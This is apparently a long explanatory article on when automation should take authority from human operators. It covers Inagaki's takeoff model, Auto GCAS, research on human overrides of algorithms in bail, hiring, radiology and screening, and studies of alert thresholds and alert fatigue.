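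The rule is simple, but Inagaki notes that the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to slow the aircraft. At 140 knots, the aircraft covers 72 metres of runway every second. Some pilots abort when they should have continued, and Inagaki says such mistakes lead to overrun accidents every year.

His model calculates the expected loss once an engine-failure alert has sounded. The alert may be false. The pilot may also misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, or may hesitate because she cannot tell whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions both carry costs, which depend on the circumstances. Under these assumptions, Inagaki proved that authority should depend on how close the aircraft is to V1:

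- When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- When it has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed, the computer should have authority.
- At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

The change makes sense because delay becomes more dangerous as the aircraft speeds up. At low speed, the pilot has enough runway left to check the instruments and still stop safely. Near V1, a second's hesitation can turn a safe abort into an overrun. The proof does not give a single speed at which authority should pass to the computer, so an airline would have to work that out from the reliability of its sensors, the performance of its pilots and the losses at each speed.

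A better display is a possible but limited alternative to this transfer. An "Engine failure" message calls for the pilot to stop before V1 and to continue after it, and pilots sometimes misjudge which applies. Inagaki's analysis showed that if pilots are to keep authority throughout, the display must tell them directly to "Go" or "Abort". Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested this idea in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* and found that such messages were more effective than the conventional caution. They also warned that the advice is "time-fragile", because a correct "Abort" message may be wrong a moment later. They argued that this could affect pilots' trust in the system and confidence in themselves, and proposed a display showing how soon the advice would expire.

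Inagaki writes that in experiments he, Takae and Moray reported in 1999, a better interface alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority shifted between people and automation. He gives no figures for the difference, so the finding supports the direction of his analysis but does not show how much shifting authority would improve an airline's safety.

### A machine that overrides the pilot

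Fighter aircraft already carry a system that takes control when the pilot runs out of time. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, protects pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

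The system locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path meets the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 G, according to the U.S. Air Force. It then returns control to the pilot. The recovery starts without pilot input, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

The late timing keeps needless interventions rare. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes a recovery that begins "at the last instant". Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened early would constantly interrupt them. A pilot aware of the danger would normally have pulled up by the last instant, so not having done so is strong evidence that the pilot needs help. A warning could not wait that long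 because an unconscious or disoriented pilot would have no time to respond, if the pilot could respond at all.

U.S. Air Force tests that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The tests are good evidence that the recovery manoeuvre works once it starts, but weaker evidence of how the system copes with the full variety of operational flying, which only service could show. The Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in September 2014. It first saved a pilot during a steep strafing attack, and Air Force Magazine reports that it pulled the aircraft up a split second before impact. In 2016 it saved a pilot who had passed out.

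*Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) reports that by November 2022 the Air Force Safety Center had credited the system with saving 15 people, based on 11 saved F-16s and three F-22 incidents. An undated tally in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots for the 11 F-16s, so the other three people would be the F-22 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, considers only one of the F-22 incidents a definite save. They disagree because a save depends on what would have happened without the system. An unconscious pilot would clearly have crashed, but a conscious one might have recovered in time. Even so, the F-16 saves alone exceed the forecast of ten lives that DefenceTalk reported before the system entered service, although they had not yet reached the forecast of 14 aircraft.

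Losses are much less well documented than saves. The laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from this kind of crash, and one of its experts said it had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that carry it. The published tallies cannot confirm either claim, because they count saves but leave out any equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. They also come from organisations that developed or promoted the system. The Air Force has been confident enough to extend it to the F-35, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) described further expansion and upgrades on the F-16.

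Pilots resisted the idea at first. Mark Ruddell of the Safety Center told Cremedas that their attitude used to be "I don't like the computer flying my airplane". He now hears from pilots who want to know when their aircraft will get the system, and from others who have lost friends it might have saved. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) had considered it an open question whether people would accept automation that takes authority when time is short. Auto GCAS fits the pattern in the driving experiments because it does what the pilot has failed to do, and acts too late to interfere with most of what she wants to do.

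### Whether a person should keep the final say

A terrain map covers only one well-understood danger, so a good record there does not justify giving machines authority everywhere. Machines can fail because of broken hardware, faulty software or bad data. Inagaki points out that operators who know this may feel obliged to constantly watch a machine that has authority, in addition to doing their other work. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett describes human operators as "poor monitors" and criticises most autonomous systems because they cannot recognise their own limits and call for help.

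Giving the machine authority can also leave the operator less able to step in. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), non-pilots worked with an automated pilot on a simulated sea-surveillance mission. In one version they had to intervene to keep the aircraft away from enemy ships, and in the other the automated pilot avoided the ships by itself. The second version suffered less damage, although its missions took longer. But when the workload was high, only 44.4 percent of its users passed a question about the situation, compared with 70.3 percent of those who had to intervene. This matters for the expected-value criterion because an operator's miss rate may rise once the machine takes over, so an organisation that compares error rates measured before the change may overestimate how well she will catch the machine's mistakes.

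The criterion requires a base rate and error rates, which nobody has for unforeseen situations. Billings's case for human command therefore still holds outside the conditions in which engineers have tested the machine, provided the operator has time to think.

Accountability is the third reason for keeping a person in charge. Inagaki and Sheridan quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which required drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out a machine that brakes without the driver's command. But authority does not make anyone safer if the operator has no time to use it, and Inagaki and Sheridan also question whether it is wise to blame an operator in that position merely because she held full authority on paper.

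Replying to the case for human control, William Rouse argued that a person with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. When she is overloaded, having to switch on the aid or approve its action adds another task, so the aid may have to step in by itself. Rouse wrote that the idea emerged in 1974, during an Air Force project in which researchers found that a pilot and a computer could choose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. They concluded that a task need not belong permanently to either the pilot or the computer. Engineers now call a system adaptive if it shifts tasks or authority between person and machine as conditions change.

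Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether the operator or the computer should start a shift in control. Inagaki reviews experiments in which people handled several tasks at once. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found that participants managed one of their tasks more efficiently when they could choose when to automate another. Hilburn and colleagues (1993) found a slight disadvantage when the computer made that choice. But Harris and colleagues (1994) found that computer control of the shift could be more beneficial when workload changed abruptly, and their earlier study (1993) found that tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation when they should have used it. The last two results support Rouse, who had sudden overload and fatigue in mind, but they do not justify taking the choice away from an operator who is alert and has time.

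The choice also depends on what the organisation wants to improve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated the response to a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant, comparing a computer that waited for approval, one that allowed a limited time for a veto, and one that acted and then informed the operator. The time-limited veto gave the shortest expected completion time, but acting first and informing afterwards put the least mental load on the operator.

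Someone must define in advance what triggers a shift in authority. The simplest trigger is an event that sensors can detect, such as an aircraft being on course to hit the ground. This is easy to implement but does not account for how busy the operator is. A system can instead measure the operator's performance or physical signs such as heart rate, although some people dislike constant monitoring and the measurements may detect a problem only after it has begun. A model of the operator could predict overload earlier, but only if it is accurate.

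Triggers can also be too sensitive. If a small change in a measurement passes control to the machine and another small change passes it back, the operator has to keep readjusting. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Designers can reduce this switching by requiring a clear change in conditions before control returns, though a driver or pilot must also be prepared to take it back.

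When there is no time to ask for approval, the machine can still announce its action before taking it. Inagaki, Itoh and Moray proposed this arrangement in 1997 as level 6.5 on the scale of automation, between level 6, where the machine allows time for a veto, and level 7, where it informs the operator only afterwards. The operator cannot veto the action, but she is less likely to mistake it for a fault and fight it.

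## Testing whether human overrides improve decisions

An organisation that gives an operator the final say expects her to correct more mistakes than she introduces. The usual argument is that she knows things the machine does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes almost every week, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

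Meehl accepted the argument but doubted that people find many real broken legs. He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and clinicians did clearly better in at most one study in six. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data, even though one would expect interviews to reveal broken legs.

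These studies mostly compare a person's decisions with a formula's. They don't show whether a person who sees the formula's answer and only occasionally overrides it can do better than the formula alone.

### Comparing the operator, the machine and the pair

To test whether overrides improve decisions, an organisation needs results on comparable cases from the operator alone, the automated adviser alone, and the operator with the adviser's advice. The adviser is useful if the operator does better with its advice than without it. The right to override is useful only if the operator with advice also does better than the adviser alone.

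Suppose that in 1,000 cases the operator alone is right 850 times, the adviser alone 900 times, and the operator with the adviser's help 880 times. The adviser has raised the operator's accuracy from 85 to 88 percent, but 20 more decisions would have been right if the operator had never overridden it. The overrides account for this entire loss. If there were 80 of them, the operator corrected 30 of the adviser's mistakes and introduced 50 new ones.

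Counting right and wrong overrides is enough only when all errors are equally serious. When a miss is much more serious than a false alarm, the organisation has to weight each override by its consequences, because dismissing a few real events can outweigh many correct dismissals.

A count of overrides also misses cases where the operator was right at first but then accepted incorrect automated advice. To find those cases, the organisation has to record the operator's judgement before she sees the advice, or withhold the advice in a random sample of cases.

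### When nobody sees the other outcome

Evaluating an override requires knowing what would have happened without it, which is often unknown. An operator who shuts down a pump because of an alarm never learns whether the pump would have failed, nor does a judge who jails a defendant before trial learn whether he would have come to court. Outcomes are known only for defendants the judge released, and she released them because they seemed safe. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

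In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether overrides improved the decisions of 62 bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested for a new crime, and recommended detaining the riskiest 16 percent. The judges were free to disagree, and in 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 they overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

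A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may simply tolerate more risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many of the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been rearrested if released. Some of those people had been in jail, so the researchers could not get this number directly from the records.

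The missing information could be estimated because the court's shift system matched judges with defendants more or less by chance. Every judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. For each score cut-off, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the defendants they released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone, which gave an estimated misconduct rate for the whole group, including the defendants whom stricter judges had jailed. Without this estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from none, if all the jailed defendants would have offended, to 98 percent, if all would have behaved well.

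Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate has a standard error of 14 points. Releasing everyone would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, compared with 15.9 percent among the defendants the judges released.

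Other goals, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally, do not seem to explain the judges' decisions. Weighting each offence by its social cost left the result almost unchanged, at 91 percent, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants. The law also allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing would be much harder to test in this way, since judges may legitimately weigh several aims when passing sentence.

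Judges also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because they made leniency easier to defend. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, while misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The quality of decisions therefore can't be inferred from a fall in overrides or from a high override rate, such as hospitals report for medication alerts.

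### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 445 managers at 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was a serious problem, as the median worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25 percent.

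Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a green applicant to hire a yellow one, or passed over a green or yellow applicant to hire a red one. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions open to them. Among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for about 6 percent less time.

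Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, but some applicants were passed over one month and hired later, so their stays can be compared with those of the people chosen ahead of them. Applicants rated green who were first passed over for someone rated red stayed 14 percent longer than that person, and those rated yellow stayed 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only about 4 percent longer, a difference too small to be sure of. At the firms that recorded output, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, which is evidence against the possibility that they were giving up length of stay to get faster workers.

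This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because applicants were not randomly assigned to managers. The data also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would seem to have made an exception. Averaging over many rounds of hiring reduces that problem but does not remove it. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that managers' own impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs or jobs that involve teamwork.

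### Radiologists who see an AI's estimate

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists working alone, an AI working alone, and radiologists assisted by the AI. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the AI's estimated probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, with both, and with neither.

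Hospital records could not show which diagnoses were correct, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and doctors give the tests that exist mainly to patients whom a radiologist has flagged. Agarwal and colleagues instead had five experienced chest specialists assess every patient, and used their average opinion as the standard. Assessing every patient avoids the selection problem, but the specialists' average opinion may sometimes be wrong.

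The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved theirs closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent, so they did have useful information of their own. A statistical combination of their unaided reports and the AI's estimates was more accurate than the AI alone, but the radiologists could not combine the two as well themselves.

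The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, but this alone cannot explain the harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still improves. They also treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist judges a faint shadow harmless, and the AI reports a 40 percent chance of disease because of the same shadow. She would be counting the shadow twice if she raised her own estimate in response.

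The experiment used an image classifier published in 2019. A more accurate model would leave radiologists fewer mistakes to correct, and their remaining advantage would depend on facts that the hospital had not given the model.

### Whose overrides help

About 10 percent of the bail judges did better than the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain it. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into earlier and later halves and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two. They then compared a stronger group of judges with a weaker one, because estimates for single judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably.

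The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar risk scores. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but no other background characteristic, including experience, political affiliation and a law degree, clearly distinguished the two groups.

The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were more likely to detain defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose files noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although such factors did predict misconduct. In a survey answered by 28 judges, the weaker group put more weight on race, and the stronger group put more on mental health, drug use and money.

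Weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate did not measurably change after such cases.

Angelova and colleagues then built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The stronger judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they had useful information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so they would have decided better by sticking to their own habits. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and they propose giving the algorithm the facts that good judges use and giving judges regular feedback on outcomes.

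In radiology too, seniority is a poor guide to who benefits from AI help. About 48 percent of the radiologists improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

An organisation that wants to give its best operators wider authority has to score many overrides by each operator. If an operator is right in 12 of 20 overrides, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. Pooling overrides by the reason given may be more informative, because many operators can give the same reason, such as "sensor under repair". If overrides made for that reason usually prove right, engineers can also build the reason into the machine.

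### Results across many experiments

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether pairing people with AI improved performance depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone on tasks that involved choosing among options. They seemed to do better on tasks that involved creating something, such as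 text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance.

The benchmark is demanding because researchers identify the better partner only after seeing the results, and if the two are nearly equal, the winner's score is partly luck. An organisation that cannot lawfully let a machine decide alone may care more about the comparison with unaided people, which favours the pair. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since. If the pattern holds, stronger models will make overrides harder to justify in tasks where the machine has all the relevant facts.

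Randomised trials differ on how much doctors gain from a model's advice. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half the physicians use the language model GPT-4. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided doctors. In a 2025 trial on treatment decisions, 92 physicians scored about 43 percent with GPT-4 and 36 percent without it. The model alone scored about 44 percent, so doctors who used it gained nearly all of its advantage over unaided doctors but did not measurably improve on its score.

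Tests on written cases favour a language model over doctors, because the cases contain everything the model needs and the doctors have no patient to examine. In a 2025 study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, a model checked clinicians' work during live visits and alerted them to possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, reviewing physicians found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the alerts. This is good evidence for installing the model, but the study cannot show whether clinicians were right to override it, because the model never decided alone.

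### Sending each case to the best decider

If people combine advice badly with their own judgement, an organisation can instead assign each case to either a person or a model. A method called learning to defer trains the model to make this choice. The training data include both a person's decision and the right answer for each case. The model can either answer or pass the case to a person, and its training score falls if it answers wrongly or passes on a case that the person got wrong. The score can also include a penalty for using the person's time. The model learns to pass on the cases that people tend to decide better than it does. These may differ from the cases that are hardest for the model, since some of those are hard for people too.

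In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues used past British breast-screening records to test a related system that learned when to accept an AI's verdict and when to leave the decision to clinicians. Compared with the usual reading by two people, it produced 25 percent fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 percent. Because the test used past records, it could not show how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases the system left to them. They might expect more disease or read more carefully.

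Agarwal and colleagues worked out a simpler rule that uses only the AI's estimate to route each case. For one lung finding, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100. If a miss cost far more, radiologists would take part in about half of cases, and in most of those they would do better without seeing the AI's estimate. The best version of the rule made fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone and saved about $5 of their time per case.

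The largest trial of routing, Sweden's MASAI trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI scored scans from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes. The AI therefore determined how many radiologists read each scan, but radiologists decided which women to call back.

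A cancer that screening misses stays hidden until it causes symptoms or appears at a later screen. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

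| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was acceptably safe on this measure. It did not establish a reduction, and Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), noted that the trial was too small to show superiority. The evidence that AI increased the share of cancers found at screening is stronger. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44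 percent, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

MASAI tested the routing and the marks on the scans together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues came closer to that in a Spanish trial, where an AI declared low-risk scans normal without a radiologist and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that they ran both this procedure and standard double reading on the same 31,301 women. The AI procedure reduced radiologists' workload by 64 percent and found more cancers. Because radiologists also read the cleared scans as part of standard double reading, they could catch cancers that the AI would have dismissed. An organisation can use the same design to test a machine's authority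 before granting it, although cancers that both procedures miss will be found only later.

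## Setting alert thresholds and limiting alert fatigue

The threshold that designers set for an alert largely determines how often an operator must choose between following it and overriding it. If an event occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases, an alert that catches 95 percent of events but sounds wrongly in 5 percent of other cases will sound 5,090 times in 100,000 cases. Only 95 of those alerts, or 1.9 percent, will be true.

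The alert detects the event well (d′ = 3.3), but the event is rare. The table shows how changing the alert's threshold trades misses against false alarms over the same 100,000 cases.

| Share of events caught | Events missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 16,750 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 80% | 20 | 717 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

As the alert is set to catch more events, each extra event caught brings more false alerts. Raising the share of events caught from 50 to 80 percent adds about 22 false alerts per extra event, raising it from 80 to 95 percent adds 285, and raising it from 95 to 99 percent adds about 2,900. An organisation that considers a miss as bad as 100 false alerts should set this alert to catch about 83 percent of events.

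That calculation treats every false alert as equally harmful, however many there are. If frequent false alerts also make operators less likely to respond to true ones, a low threshold can reduce the number of events they respond to. Suppose operators would respond to every true alert at a threshold that catches 80 percent of events. Lowering the threshold to catch 99 percent would then increase the number of events they respond to only if they still responded to more than about 81 percent of true alerts.

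Alert fatigue is a weaker or slower response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. If operators distrust the alert, it has to become more accurate. If they are overloaded, they need fewer alerts in total. If they have stopped noticing a familiar message, repeating it less often may be enough.

### Learned distrust

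The "cry wolf" explanation is that people who have experienced many false alarms stop believing the true ones. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested it with 32 students who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. A quarter of the students had no alert, and a quarter had a perfect one. The rest had alerts that were right in 60 percent of trials. For some of these students, all the errors were false alarms, and for the others, all were misses.

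Students with no alert spotted failures with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.0, compared with 2.6 for those whose alert missed failures and 2.0 for those whose alert gave false alarms. The false-alarm group still accepted 93 percent of true alerts, and did worse mainly because they also accepted 35 percent of false ones.

False alarms also affected what students did while the alert was silent. Before any alert had sounded in a trial, the group with false alarms tracked the target worse than the group with the perfect alert. The students with false alarms had apparently started checking the gauge themselves, although their alert never missed a failure. Students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study behaved similarly, ignoring green signals after too many false red ones.

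In a second pair of experiments, pilots performed better with an alert that missed fewer conflicts but gave more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task while looking for conflicts on a traffic display. The alert was right 75 percent of the time in both experiments, but the researchers lowered its threshold in the second. It then caught 91 percent of conflicts, up from 78 percent, and sounded in 47 percent of cases without a conflict, up from 29 percent. The pilots complied less with this alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

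The two results probably differ because Dixon's alert gave far more false alarms. It sounded in 80 percent of trials without a failure, so the students could infer very little from hearing it. With a lower threshold, Wickens and Colcombe's alert still separated conflicts from non-conflicts about as well as before. A moderate number of false alarms may therefore be acceptable in exchange for fewer misses, at least when checking an alert is quick.

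Field data from air traffic control show little sign of the cry-wolf effect. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records surrounding 495 alerts that warned controllers of two aircraft coming too close. Of these alerts, 45 percent were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or answered them later. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), found no link between false alerts and aircraft losing their required separation.

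*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) reported that controllers at en-route centres did not respond to 62 percent of conflict alerts, and those at airports and their approaches did not respond to 44 percent. None of the alerts that got no response led to an operational error. When controllers did act, they had done so before the alert 67 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were nuisances. Only 45 percent were false, but the nuisance figure also includes correct alerts about conflicts the controller had already solved.

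The studies are reassuring about conflicts that controllers had already noticed. They provide much less evidence about the rare alerts to conflicts that controllers have missed, which are the ones the system exists to catch. Some systems also perform far worse than the American ones. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. These false alerts occurred partly because the system combined aircraft positions from misaligned sensors. With so many false alerts, controllers there would find it hard to treat the next one as urgent.

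### Matching, overload and habituation

People may also respond more often to alarms that are right more often. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested this in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), using alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's accuracy, and the others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

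Operators who cannot check an alarm make more errors than necessary if they match their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If an alarm is true 75 percent of the time, responding every time is right in 75 percent of cases, while responding to a random three-quarters of alarms is right in only 62.5 percent. With the alert in the opening example, a person who matched perfectly would answer 1.9 percent of alerts and catch about two of the 95 events. Operators who have their own evidence can choose which alerts to answer, so they may lose less. Response rates alone don't show whether an operator is choosing alerts this way or at random.

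Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) separated the effects of overload from those of habituation in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians, who received drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. A quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

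With each additional reminder in a visit, the likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 percent, and it fell by another 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference to acceptance. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although it should have if clinicians were simply becoming used to them. The data are observational, and patients who set off many reminders may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that too many uninformative messages in a visit reduce acceptance more than a heavy workload or growing familiarity with an alert does.

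People do habituate to computer security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues tracked people's brain activity and eye movements over a working week and found that they paid less attention to warnings they saw repeatedly, though their attention partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, phone users also became less likely to heed warnings about app permissions, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing appearance. A clinician's reminder concerns a new patient each time, which may be why the clinicians in Ancker's study did not show the same decline.

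### How accurate an alert must be

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70 percent of the time. They chose studies in which participants could see the raw data, knew that the aid made mistakes, and were compared with people working without it.

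Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis more formally for the FAA in *Separation Management*, using 12 studies. They estimated 65 percent, close to the original, but with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent. They found no statistically reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, false-alarm rate or positive predictive value. The existing experiments therefore support a rough link between accuracy and benefit, but not a cut-off at 70 percent.

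The estimate is also based on the share of correct answers, which is a poor measure when events are rare. The alert in the opening example would pass easily, with 95 percent correct. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed a tool that predicts aircraft conflicts. The tool's share of correct answers was above the interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and below the interval when they counted none of them.

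The 70 percent threshold also faces a theoretical objection, since the ideal user in Meyer and Kuchar's calculations can ignore a weak adviser. Whether an aid does harm therefore depends on its users, the difficulty of the task and their other duties. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better to ignore it. Comparing operators' performance with and without the alert is more useful to an organisation than checking whether the alert passes 70 percent.

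### What clinical overrides mean

Doctors override most warnings about prescriptions. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found override rates between 49 and 96 percent. Such figures don't prove alert fatigue, though they are often cited as proof, because a doctor is right to override a false alert. If alerts had a positive predictive value of 1.9 percent, even a perfect operator would override 98 percent of them.

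An override can also be a considered response to a true alert. A doctor may know that two drugs interact but prescribe both because the patient needs them, then order extra blood tests. The computer records this override the same way it records one by a doctor who dismissed the alert without reading it.

Reviewers judge whether an override was appropriate by comparing the patient's record with criteria written in advance. They may accept an override of an allergy warning, for example, if the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Clinicians had overridden 53 percent of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers classed about 53 percent of the overrides they sampled as appropriate. They classed 92 percent of overridden allergy alerts this way, but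 only 12 percent of overridden alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function.

Clinicians overrode both types of alert a little under 80 percent of the time, so the override rate alone would not have shown that contrast. The hospital could safely have cut many allergy alerts, but clinicians were ignoring good advice in the kidney alerts.

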